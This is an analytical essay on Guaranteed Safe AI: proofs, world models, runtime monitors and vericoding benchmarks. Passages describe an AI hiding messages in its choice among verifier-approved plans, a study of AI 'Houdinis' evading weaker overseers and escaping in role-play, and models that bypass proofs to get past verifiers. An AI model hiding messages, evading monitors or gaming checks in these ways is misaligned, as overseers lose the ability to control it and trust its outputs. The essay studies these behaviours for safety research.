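| Convergent estimate alone (level 6) | With unlimited computation the estimate becomes a correct bound | Borderline, and outside ARIA's range |
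| Evaluations or red-teaming alone | How the system behaved in the cases that people tried | Excluded |

Convergent estimates are borderline because of what Ammann calls missing modes. A mode is a cluster of likely scenarios, such as all the hours in which an ice storm hits the town. Suppose the world model includes such storms, and they knock out all three generators in 1 hour out of 5,000, which is twice the risk that the specification allows. With a model this simple, a computer could draw simulated hours at random, and the rule of three would show how far to trust the result. For complicated models, programs often have to move step by step from one scenario to a similar one. Such a program might run for a week simulating only mild spring days before it reached its first ice storm, and until then its estimate of the risk would be close to zero. A proof that it would eventually reach one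 is little help to someone who has to choose generators this afternoon.

Adversarial training, in which a second process searches for cases that the estimate gets wrong, should help the estimate converge sooner. ARIA's programme at first aimed only for sound bounds, but Dalrymple reports that it later widened its scope to levels 7 to 9, which allows convergent estimates if they use adversarial training. Bengio's plans also rely on convergent estimates.

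Dickson points out that the ladder includes level 0, so almost anything might technically count as GS AI. That reading is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which makes quantitative guarantees the core feature of the family. Level 0 is better understood as the baseline for measuring progress. Dickson's stronger objection is that an estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is of little interest, and that a convincing bound near zero would require an extremely detailed model of the machine and its surroundings. A broad definition therefore makes guarantees easier to produce, but it may not make it any easier to produce the ones that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

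The broad definition also makes it harder to say why the car's clean record is not a guarantee. The rule of three is a theorem with explicit assumptions. If the trials are independent and the probability of failure is constant, the bound will be correct in at least 95% of such experiments. The remaining 5% doesn't disqualify it, since the tester can demand 99.9% confidence and accept a bound of about 7 per million. The two methods differ in what they assume about the world. The tester assumes that tomorrow's roads will resemble yesterday's, while the verifier assumes that a description of roads, brakes and weather is accurate and derives from it what will happen tomorrow. Which assumption is more likely to be true depends on how well people understand the domain, and for a language model talking to strangers, it may be the tester's.

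### A portfolio for an unknown deadline

In the discussion section, Dalrymple and colleagues call for an "anytime" portfolio of research. The term comes from computing, where a user can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment and still get the best answer it has found so far. Nobody knows when AI will become dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. If that happens within two years, people will have to use the best tests available, perhaps with proofs about a few critical components, but full gatekeepers may be ready if it takes fifteen. Ammann defends the portfolio as a way to have the most effective feasible techniques at each stage, and calls GS AI a critical part of it.

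*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also recommends defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This helps even a system with a proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier proves a plan has at most a 3 in a million chance of causing a shortage, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that the world model contains a serious mistake. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possible mistake. Tests that catch four out of five such mistakes would cut the chance of an undetected one to 1 in 100, whereas improving the proved bound to 1 in a million would barely reduce the total risk. Ammann writes that GS AI methods can be combined with current ones and do not aim to replace them.

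She also thinks current methods fall short only for some systems. GS AI is meant for AI that is too dangerous for people to deal with directly, for example because it could manipulate them or copy itself out of its developer's control, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics in simulation. Within that range, it suits domains that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. This is a large exception to the abstract's "necessity", since chatbots are one of the most widely used kinds of AI and she expects their safety to come from something else.

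Some of the advocates' other work is closer to the paper's portfolio than to its abstract. Dalrymple criticises evaluations in his ARIA thesis, but he also describes his programme there as "deeply complementary" to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and says that the world needs both. Tegmark, Bengio and Stuart Russell were on the planning committee for the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety. Its chapters cover risk assessment, the monitoring of AI systems and societal resilience, and verification is one topic among these. Its contents do not show how Tegmark, Bengio and Russell would divide a budget, but someone who held claim (d), that other methods deserve little or no effort, would not have helped to plan it.

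The admission about interpretable policies concerns a different alternative, which replaces one kind of proof with another. Tegmark gives a toy example in a talk called *Provably Safe AI* (also the title of McCluskey's review). His group trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated tool to extract its method as Python code, and then proved in Dafny, a language for formal verification, that the code adds all numbers correctly. A million correct sums would have supported only an upper bound of about 3 failures per million similar sums, whereas the proof covers every pair of numbers.

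In another talk with the same title, Tegmark presents a related method in which AI writes verified code from the start and people deploy the code instead of the network. He reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He also reports that the success rate for automatically verifying programs rose from 68% to 96% in one year.

Addition is especially well suited to proof because its specification mentions only inputs and outputs. If Tegmark's tool extracted a rule from the self-driving car's network, such as braking when a pedestrian is less than 30 metres ahead, a proof that the code follows the rule would not show whether the car can stop in time on ice.

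## The jobs that testing, monitoring and interpretability do inside a provable system

Any proof about outcomes depends on observation. Nobody can prove that a car will stop in time on ice, for example, without first measuring how well its tyres grip. People have to observe the world before they write the proof, to learn what they can assume, and afterwards, to check that those assumptions still hold. The advocates' own designs include both kinds of work, as following one plan through such a system shows.

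### A plan for a battery

Suppose the town with the grid AI buys a large battery. Batteries can catch fire if they overheat, so the specification requires this one to stay below 50°C. The AI proposes to draw 20 megawatts from it for the next hour.

The world model must describe how fast the battery warms up, so engineers run it at various loads and measure its temperature. On average, each megawatt warms it by 0.75°C over an hour, though the figure varies with the weather. The engineers put a range of 0.6 to 0.9°C into the model and check the range with 300 new runs. If no run falls outside it, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of similar runs would. Dalrymple and colleagues plan for work of this kind. In their example of a self-driving car, developers learn some parts of the world model from data, while experts write others by hand.

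The specification mentions only the battery. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to look for gaps in a specification by generating surprising implications and counterexamples. Such a system might produce a plan that keeps the battery cool by diverting water from the transformer next door, which then burns out. The engineers never meant to allow that, so they add a limit for the transformer. This is a form of red-teaming, and like other red-teaming, it can't show that no gaps remain.

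The verifier can start its proof only at this point. The battery starts the hour at 30°C or less, so it will end the hour at no more than 30 + 20 × 0.9 = 48°C, and the plan passes. This step needs no data, but it depends on the computer working correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose fitting security-critical devices with sensors for conditions such as temperature, magnetic fields and pressure, so that a device can alert its network and erase its secret keys when someone tampers with it.

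Ten minutes into the hour, the battery is at 34°C, which is harmless but above the model's maximum of 33°C. A coolant pump has failed, and at this rate the battery will reach 54°C by the end of the hour. *Runtime monitoring* means watching a deployed system for signs that the assumptions behind its guarantee have failed. The monitor detects the discrepancy while the battery is still 16 degrees below its limit, and a backup controller disconnects the battery and starts another generator. The proof was correct, but it would not have prevented a fire without the monitor.

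Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this arrangement because switching off an AI can be dangerous, such as when it is driving a car. In their self-driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions, because it takes over when the main model has turned out to be wrong. The only assumption the town's backup needs is that a disconnected battery will not keep heating up.

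### A model that is vague on purpose

The failed pump illustrates a general objection in Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), that proofs concern systems of symbols and not the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software. He concludes that people may at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour, over short periods.

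In her 2025 reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. But she argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. Her example is a model that limits a temperature to below 50 without specifying its exact value.

The battery's model predicts a temperature of 48°C or less at the end of the hour, which is true if the battery actually reaches 43°C. A prediction of exactly 45°C would be more informative but false. Ammann calls a cautious model like the battery's a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and usually for more. Whatever the verifier proves about every case in such a model is therefore also true of the real case.

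The drawback is that the verifier rejects some safe plans. If the AI asks for 24 megawatts, the model's upper bound on the temperature is 30 + 24 × 0.9 = 51.6°C, so the verifier rejects the plan. But at the average rate of warming, the battery would have reached only 48°C.

Dickson and Ammann also disagree about a much harder case, whether a new virus could harm people. Dickson thinks a precise answer would require simulating a human body's 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated a single simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that nobody needs such precision to guarantee that a virus will not infect people. Scientists could check each protein that the virus codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. This test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, much as the battery's model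 rules out 24 megawatts.

Her proposal makes the calculation far smaller, but it still depends on a complete list of those surface proteins and reliable knowledge of how they interact, much of which has to come from laboratories. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds stresses how much of biology is unknown and complains that introducing a world model doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Omohundro answered, in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. They assume that a biosafety board, for example, would handle the biology by drawing up a list of safe sequences. That would leave only the much easier task of proving that a synthesis machine makes nothing else.

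Ammann's reply therefore refutes the claim that a model must be exact. But it doesn't explain how anyone knows that a model is cautious enough, and engineers can't settle that just by making the model more cautious. If they widened the battery's range to 5°C per megawatt, the verifier would reject any plan for 4 megawatts or more, and the battery would be nearly useless. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that people can build overapproximations that are both sound and informative. That seems too sweeping for batteries and brakes, which engineers have long designed with safety margins, but it is harder to dismiss for viruses.

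One of Ammann's examples is a rough model that worked well without being provably sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that this approximation has no certified error bound, but adds that a runtime monitor could detect when real data departed from it and switch to a backup.

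In the comments under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro also gave experiments a foundational role, writing that engineers ground their models in fundamental physics through "extensive experiments" and formal arguments. Another commenter thought that this grounding came mostly from the experiments. In his view, someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under pressure.

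### Handing over in time

A Simplex architecture combines a clever controller, a simple, safe backup and a monitor that switches between them. The clever controller needs no guarantee, because the monitor can switch to the backup. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the design as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex, which works even if nobody can inspect the clever controller's internals.

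Ammann favours this version because the verifier has less to prove. As in one variant of Dalrymple's design, it only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system after the AI's next move.

Suppose the 24-megawatt plan that failed is run with a checker that reads the battery's temperature every ten minutes and a backup that needs up to ten minutes to disconnect the battery. At 24 megawatts, the battery warms by at most 3.6°C in ten minutes. The AI may continue for another ten minutes only if the battery is sure to be below 50°C after twenty, ten for the AI and ten for the backup. The current reading must therefore be below 50 − 7.2 = 42.8°C.

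On an average day, the battery warms by 3°C every ten minutes. After forty minutes it is at 42°C, so the AI continues. Ten minutes later it is at 45°C, and the backup takes over. The town gets fifty minutes of a plan that the proof covering the full hour would have rejected, and the checker never has to predict more than twenty minutes ahead.

Short horizons also limit the harm from a wrong model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that a verifier has proved safe relative to a world model. If the model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the policy will stay safe for $n$ steps with probability at least

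$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1 in 10,000 per hour, this comes to 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. The paper suggests deploying an AI for a fixed period. When the period ends, the AI must pass verification again, or the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. A daily deadline would give engineers 365 chances a year to compare the model with new measurements, though it would not change $\epsilon$.

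### What monitoring adds to a proof

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea. But he added, while complaining about inconsistent advocacy, that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

He would be right if the guarantee had no conditions. The advocates' guarantees do have conditions, and a short calculation shows how much monitoring can then be worth. Let $e$ be the proved limit on the probability of harm when the world model is right, $d$ the probability that the model is wrong, and $c$ the share of those errors that the monitor catches in time for the backup to prevent harm. Harm can happen in two ways. Either the model is right and the plan fails anyway, which has a probability of at most $e$, or the model is wrong and the monitor misses it, which has a probability of $d(1-c)$. So

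$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le e + d(1-c)$$

The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every missed error as a disaster. For an illustration with invented figures, let $e$ be 0.000001, $d$ be 0.01 and $c$ be 0.99. The total is then

$$0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000101,$$

or 101 in a million, of which the proof's own term contributes 1. The table shows what happens when one figure changes at a time.

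| Change | Upper limit on the risk, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 101 |
| The proved limit is a thousand times lower | 100 |
| The model is wrong half as often | 51 |
| The monitor misses half as many errors | 51 |
| There is no monitor | 10,001 |
| There is no proof, and 1 plan in 1,000 causes harm even when the model is right | 1,100 |

Removing the monitor makes the limit about a hundred times higher. Monitoring would be pointless only if $d$ were zero. But the last row is a reason not to dismiss the proof. The empirical terms dominate in this example because the proof already makes its own term tiny.

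*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly treats monitoring as the runtime counterpart of the conditions the safety argument depends on, not as a separate alarm. Some of the confusion comes from the word "guaranteed". Another commenter on Ammann's post, who works on GS AI, thinks of the approach as a few slices in a stack of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes and the next covers some of them. He added that if others agree, the name is a misnomer.

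Tests are the obvious source of figures for $d$ and $c$. If the heating rate were the only thing the model could get wrong, the engineers' 300 clean runs would support a $d$ of 1%. They could then cause 300 faults on purpose, such as stopping the pump. If the monitor caught every one in time, that would support a $c$ of 99%. So 600 trials would support a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, with roughly 90% confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take 30,000 trials without a fire to support the same figure.

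This saving disappears if the deliberate faults do not resemble the real ones. A monitor that shares a thermometer with the controller will miss the error if the thermometer reads too low. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in components that learn. It favours combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. An opponent could also choose a fault that the monitor does not cover.

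Monitoring helps most when a problem develops slowly and people can still reverse it, as with a warming battery. With a DNA synthesis machine, the first sign of a wrong model might be a sick patient. In that case $c$ is close to zero, the limit is about $e + d$, and safety depends almost entirely on getting the model right beforehand.

### Interpretability as a supplier of code

Interpretability's job in these designs is to produce something for the verifier to check. Tegmark and Omohundro list three goals for it: diagnosing a network's trustworthiness, improving it, and guaranteeing it. They write that researchers will achieve the third if interpretability tools can convert what a network has learned into verified code.

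Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from deploying the code instead of the network. They think neural networks have an advantage in learning a good algorithm, but that ordinary software can run the algorithm just as well once training has found it. Training can gradually adjust a network's numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors, while a search through all possible Python programs has no such direction to follow.

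This plan depends less on accurate interpretability than diagnosis does. A researcher who studies a network's internals and declares it honest may have misread them, and everyone else has to trust that reading. If a tool extracts code from the network and the code passes the verifier, nobody needs to know whether the tool described the network correctly. A poor extraction makes the code less capable, but the verifier will still reject unsafe code if the specification and world model are sound.

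Tegmark's toy example of addition came from a trial of the plan. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested a fully automatic method called MIPS on 62 small tasks, such as adding binary numbers or summing the last two items in a list. For each task, they trained recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a memory from step to step. They looked for the smallest network that made no mistakes on the test examples, then simplified its internal numbers as far as they could without reducing its accuracy.

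In the network that adds binary numbers, about ten thousand recorded memory states fell into four tight clusters, the number that two bits can represent. One bit was the digit to write down, and the other was the carry. Once MIPS has reduced a network's memory to bits or whole numbers, it can describe everything the network does in a finite table, and it then searches for the simplest formula that reproduces the table.

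For binary addition, it found that in each column the network writes a 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the two digits and the carry) are 1, and carries a 1 if at least two are. This is the method children learn for adding in columns. It is easy to prove correct, because if the carry into one column is right, so is the carry into the next.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 by writing Python from examples. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and 19 went unsolved. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS's success rate of just over half applies only to tasks that a network had mastered. Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong numbers into the table. Others failed because the network stored information in continuous quantities, as it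 did when finding the most frequent number in a list.

They counted a task as solved if the Python program made no mistakes in testing. The only proof they report is for the program that adds binary numbers, which they had to verify by hand. Tegmark said in his talk that this example led him to think the plan is "actually not impossible".

Researchers have since tried the idea on much larger networks. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each word draws on other words in the text. They recorded the heads' attention patterns on simple stories and had another language model write Python programs to reproduce them. This cost about $150 for four models, the largest with around 3 billion adjustable numbers. Fewer than 1,000 programs were enough to match the heads of three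 of the models with a median overlap of up to 70%, where 100% would be a perfect copy.

When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the attention heads with programs, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16%. Scores on question-answering tests held up even when programs replaced 30 to 40% of the heads. But some of those heads may have contributed little. In one model, deleting about a third of the heads hurt the scores no more than replacing them did.

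These programs only approximate the heads, so a proof about a program would guarantee nothing about the head itself. A developer could run the program in place of the head, and the proof would then apply to that part of the model. But the largest model has 672 heads, and a proof about one would not cover what the rest of the model does with its output.

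## How an assumed adversary leads Tegmark and Omohundro to put proof first

Tegmark and Omohundro rank proof above other methods largely because of the models that other people will run. Nobody can yet turn a whole language model into verified code, and a company that did so would make only its own model safe.

Suppose twenty developers each release an AI that could break into a power station's computers, and nineteen succeed in training their models never to help with an attack. The safeguards work in 95% of the models, but an attacker can choose to download the twentieth, and the power station is then no safer than if nobody had trained any safeguards.

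Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper already warned about models that outsiders can run and alter, and by 2025 Omohundro thought the problem was getting worse. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he wrote that safety would be simpler if powerful AI required trillion-dollar data centres, because governments could regulate those. But he took DeepSeek's R1 and a Microsoft paper on small models that do mathematics as signs that even a model running on a phone might be able to cause harm. His answer is to protect the attacker's targets, such as power stations, by making sure their software has no exploitable flaw, so that it doesn't matter which model the attacker downloads.

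That argument supports protecting the power station, but it doesn't show that the protection must be proven, since a firewall or an alert engineer also works against all twenty models. To argue for proof, Tegmark and Omohundro need a further assumption about how good the attacker is. Suppose the station's software has 50 exploitable flaws, and a red team finds and fixes 49 of them. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the fixes cut the chance of a break-in from about 40% to 1%. If the attacker finds every flaw, a break-in remains certain. Omohundro expects powerful AIs to be close to this perfect attacker, "likely to find every safety or security vulnerability and exploit it".

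Protecting targets has its own weakness, because every target needs protection. Verifying one town's power station does not protect the next town's. With DNA synthesis, one unprotected machine anywhere might be enough to start a pandemic, just as one careless developer was enough in the example. A rule about machines should be easier to enforce than a rule about model files, which anyone can copy, but the world would have to replace a great deal of equipment. In the discussion under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro agreed that the transition to provably safe technology would be very challenging and "may involve great hardship and loss of life". Until the transition is complete, most targets will depend on methods that he ranks lower.

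### What Omohundro grants to other methods

In the 2025 comment, Omohundro claims that any approach "which is effective against powerful AIs" must use formal methods. This is claim (b), that any safe system must include proof, restricted to systems that have to withstand powerful AI. He supports it by saying that a complex system without a proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe", which is weaker because it allows exceptions. A hydroelectric station whose sluices open only with a hand crank would be an exception, since no AI can hack a crank over the internet and we can know that without a formal proof. Omohundro could reply that a crank is not a complex system, but then removing complexity is also an effective approach, and it doesn't require formal methods.

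Even taken literally, "must use" allows other methods alongside proof, and Omohundro has said elsewhere that alignment training and testing have some value. He doesn't discuss alignment training or red-teaming in the 2025 comment. By its published timestamps, the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023) spends nine minutes of about two hours on "alignment and evaluations", and much of the rest on subjects like provable contracts, proof-carrying code and tamper-proof hardware.

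Tegmark and Omohundro rank proof above alignment training and red-teaming because of the attacker they assume. Alignment training protects people only while whoever runs the model wants to keep it, and red-teaming leaves in place any flaws the testers missed. Someone who expects weaker attackers, or attackers who mostly use well-guarded commercial models, can accept all their reasoning and still spend more on alignment training and red-teaming.

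Elsewhere on the forum, Omohundro calls formal modelling the "only practical way" to get the assurance he wants. For that assurance, engineers specify a class of adversaries and a safety criterion, such as not leaking a cryptographic key, and prove that no adversary in the class can break it. For the power station, the class might contain everyone who can send messages to its computers over the network. The proof would then cover every possible message, including those that no red team would think of, but it would not cover physical tampering. Omohundro accepts this limit, writing that physical attacks require a model of the device and proofs that go beyond today's common practice.

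The hardest adversary to account for is one who manipulates people. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann has a partial answer for an AI behind a gatekeeper. Such an AI might hide messages in its approved plans. If 1,024 different generator plans would pass the verifier, the choice among them can carry 10 bits, enough for two letters, and a year of hourly plans could spell out about 17,000 letters. She proposes that the verifier also require a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

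But the attacker's model runs outside the town's gatekeeper, so it can phone the control room and imitate the chief engineer's voice. The town's defence is staff who know to hang up and call back, and the obvious way to test whether they do is empirical, such as making a surprise fake call.

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro assumes the same kind of adversary and so expects liability law to fail. A court can make a company pay for damage its AI does only if someone can trace the damage to the company, and he expects AGI to get around cybersecurity, hide its origins and act strategically. He wants mathematically provable contracts to constrain what AI systems can do in the first place.

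One objection is that all this amounts to better computer security. A commenter on Ammann's post thought that fixing "the sorry state of software security" would be great but was not really an AI safety agenda. Another replied that no leading laboratory could stop a determined state from stealing its models, so a safe AI might not stay in safe hands. The reply is convincing but incomplete. Verified infrastructure protects a well-behaved model from thieves, but it doesn't make the model behave well.

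### Tegmark and the limits of supervision

Tegmark assumes the same adversary. In his 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he said that guardrails try to avoid harm, but that against a superintelligent adversary "trying is not enough". He wanted attacks such as hacking nuclear codes or designing a pandemic to be impossible according to the laws of physics. This is a far higher standard than a bound on probability, but he lowered it within minutes by proposing a law that would require AGI to have "quantitative safety bounds at least".

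He has also measured how well one of the main alternatives works. In *scalable oversight*, weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a study that Tegmark co-wrote, had language models play games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to evade it. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Houdini's score is $H$ and the Guard's is $G$, then

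$$\Pr(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

In each game, every model got one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. A Guard wins half the time against a Houdini with an equal score, and 1 game in 11 when its score is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

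Supervisors can manage a large gap by working in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Suppose a game favours the Guard so much that it wins half the time against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to a player's score in the game. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives the Guard a 76% chance at each step. Both steps have to succeed, so the overall chance is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%, compared with 50% for a single step. Splitting the gap into three steps would lower the chance slightly, to 56%, because each extra link can also fail.

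Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for their four games. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
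| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the Houdini hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is no better than the others, since a judge tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. All four estimates get worse as the gap grows. For comparison, the study cites American limits of less than 1 fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than 1 case of core damage per 10,000 years for nuclear reactors.

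These estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues ran games for only single steps and calculated the chains from straight lines fitted to the scores. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards, which is much less alarming than a 10% success rate for oversight. The models were also following instructions to deceive, and may behave quite differently from an AI that is trying to escape.

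Tegmark and his co-authors did not present the study as a case against oversight. They recommend games in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from intelligence than the Houdini does, and they want others to repeat the measurements in realistic settings. The purpose is to estimate the Compton constant, their term for the probability that people lose control of a powerful AI. The name comes from an apocryphal story in which the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000. Tegmark's team also proposes calculating a half-life. If oversight had a 1% chance of failing irreversibly each month, the chance of still being in control would drop to half in just under six years.

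So Tegmark treats oversight as a method whose failure rate people can measure and reduce, which conflicts with claim (d), that other methods deserve little or no effort. But the study also helps explain why he puts proof first, since a Guard, unlike a proof-checker, has to keep up with the system it watches.

### Vericoding, and a forecast from 2023

In his November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued by analogy that companies should deploy verified code instead of their most powerful neural networks. If Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, he said, nobody would put Bengio in the cockpit. They would ask him to code it up and then verify the code.

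The AI version of this is *vericoding*, in which a person writes only the specification and the AI writes the code and the proof. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge in this form. For example, cats can't write down any of what they know, while people can write down a modest fraction. If he is right, stronger AI makes his method easier, whereas it makes oversight harder. He offered no measurements to support this.

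The success rates he quoted come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored. The benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications in three languages, some of them translated from existing collections. One task is to add two numbers stored as lists of bits, and its specification requires the output to be a valid list of bits that represents their sum. The model fills in the missing code and proof, and a proof-checker examines them. If they fail, the model sees the error messages and tries again, with five attempts allowed on most tasks.

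| Language | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

Tegmark quoted the middle column, so his figures describe what nine models achieved between them. His claim that automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year needs the same caution. In that test, a person has already written the program, and the AI only adds the hints that Dafny needs to verify it. The 68% was the best single model's score in June 2024, but the 96% pools several models. The best single model reached 89%, which is still fast progress.

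Dafny does best because it hands much of the proof to an automatic solver, while a Lean user has to supply the steps. But Lean's low score was due in large part to how Bursuc and colleagues ran the test. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) tested models again on 423 of the better-specified Lean tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them in the original set-up, and the newer GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% in a similar one without extended reasoning. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason at length, search Lean's mathematical library and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty. On the hardest group, which involves arithmetic on very large numbers, it solved 20 of 62 tasks in its first twenty calls and another 22 in the next ten.

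Omohundro expected AI to produce verified systems "rapidly and cheaply", and it does so on tasks of this size. Yao calculates that the ten-call run cost about $65 for all 423 tasks, or 15 cents each, assuming ideal reuse of earlier text.

AI has also improved at proving mathematical statements. According to Ammann's post, the success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems that require computer-checkable proofs, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Bursuc and colleagues report that by August 2025 the system Seed-Prover had reached 99.6% and, together with a geometry program, had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Tegmark and Omohundro had forecast in 2023 that provable safety would "soon be technically feasible" with the help of advanced AI, and the part of that forecast about finding proofs has held up very well.

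Larger programs are a better test of the rest, because most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that easy tasks had inflated the earlier rates. They chose 77 textbook algorithms, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and wrote matching specifications in all three languages. With fifteen rounds of corrections, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Proofs about such algorithms often depend on a property of the whole data structure, which the AI has to identify before it can prove anything about the parts.

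*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested AI agents on whole software projects. It adapted 43 projects from real code, with 2,705 specifications in total, and gave agents 90 minutes for each project. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications, using libraries of intermediate results that it built up and reused across specifications, but it completed only 27 of the 43 projects. An attacker needs only one flaw, so a project with a few unproved specifications may be little safer than one with many.

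The same kind of model went from 25% to 95% on Yao's tasks so quickly that the remaining 16 projects are weak evidence of a lasting limit. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect verified code to perform as well as the network it came from, which is harder to square with the finding that agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to verify. Companies that compete on speed may not want to accept slower code in exchange for proof.

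### Proving the wrong thing

A programmer who wants a sorting program might specify only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns "1, 2, 3" meets that specification, and a proof-checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Zhao and colleagues use this omission to show why each clause of a specification matters.

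Even experts miss mistakes like this. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly. Zhao and colleagues cite a report that 10% of the specifications in another benchmark, Verina, had errors, although its makers had validated them with tests.

Ye and colleagues partly addressed this problem by letting their agents submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that several specifications contradicted each other. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs would not catch the bad sorting specification, which is consistent and very easy to satisfy. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot establish that a specification is correct or complete, so people reviewed every one by hand.

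Proofs have become easy to produce because a computer can immediately check whether an AI's attempt has succeeded, thousands of times a day if necessary. Nobody can write such a checker for specifications, because the only standard is what people want, and they often learn that from an example of what they don't want. AI can help by drafting specifications and suggesting unusual cases. Ye and colleagues had AI draft many of theirs, but a person approved each stage.

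Assuming an adversary makes errors in the specification more dangerous. Omohundro argues that powerful AIs will find every flaw in unverified code, and there is no reason to expect them to miss flaws in a specification. Some AIs already take shortcuts. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash produced solutions that the verifier accepted for 55.8% of Zhao and colleagues' tasks. The figure fell to 40.3% after an AI judge excluded solutions that used a simpler algorithm than the task required or bypassed the proof, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. If an attacker can find every mistake, the people who write the specification must make none, and they have no proof that they have succeeded.

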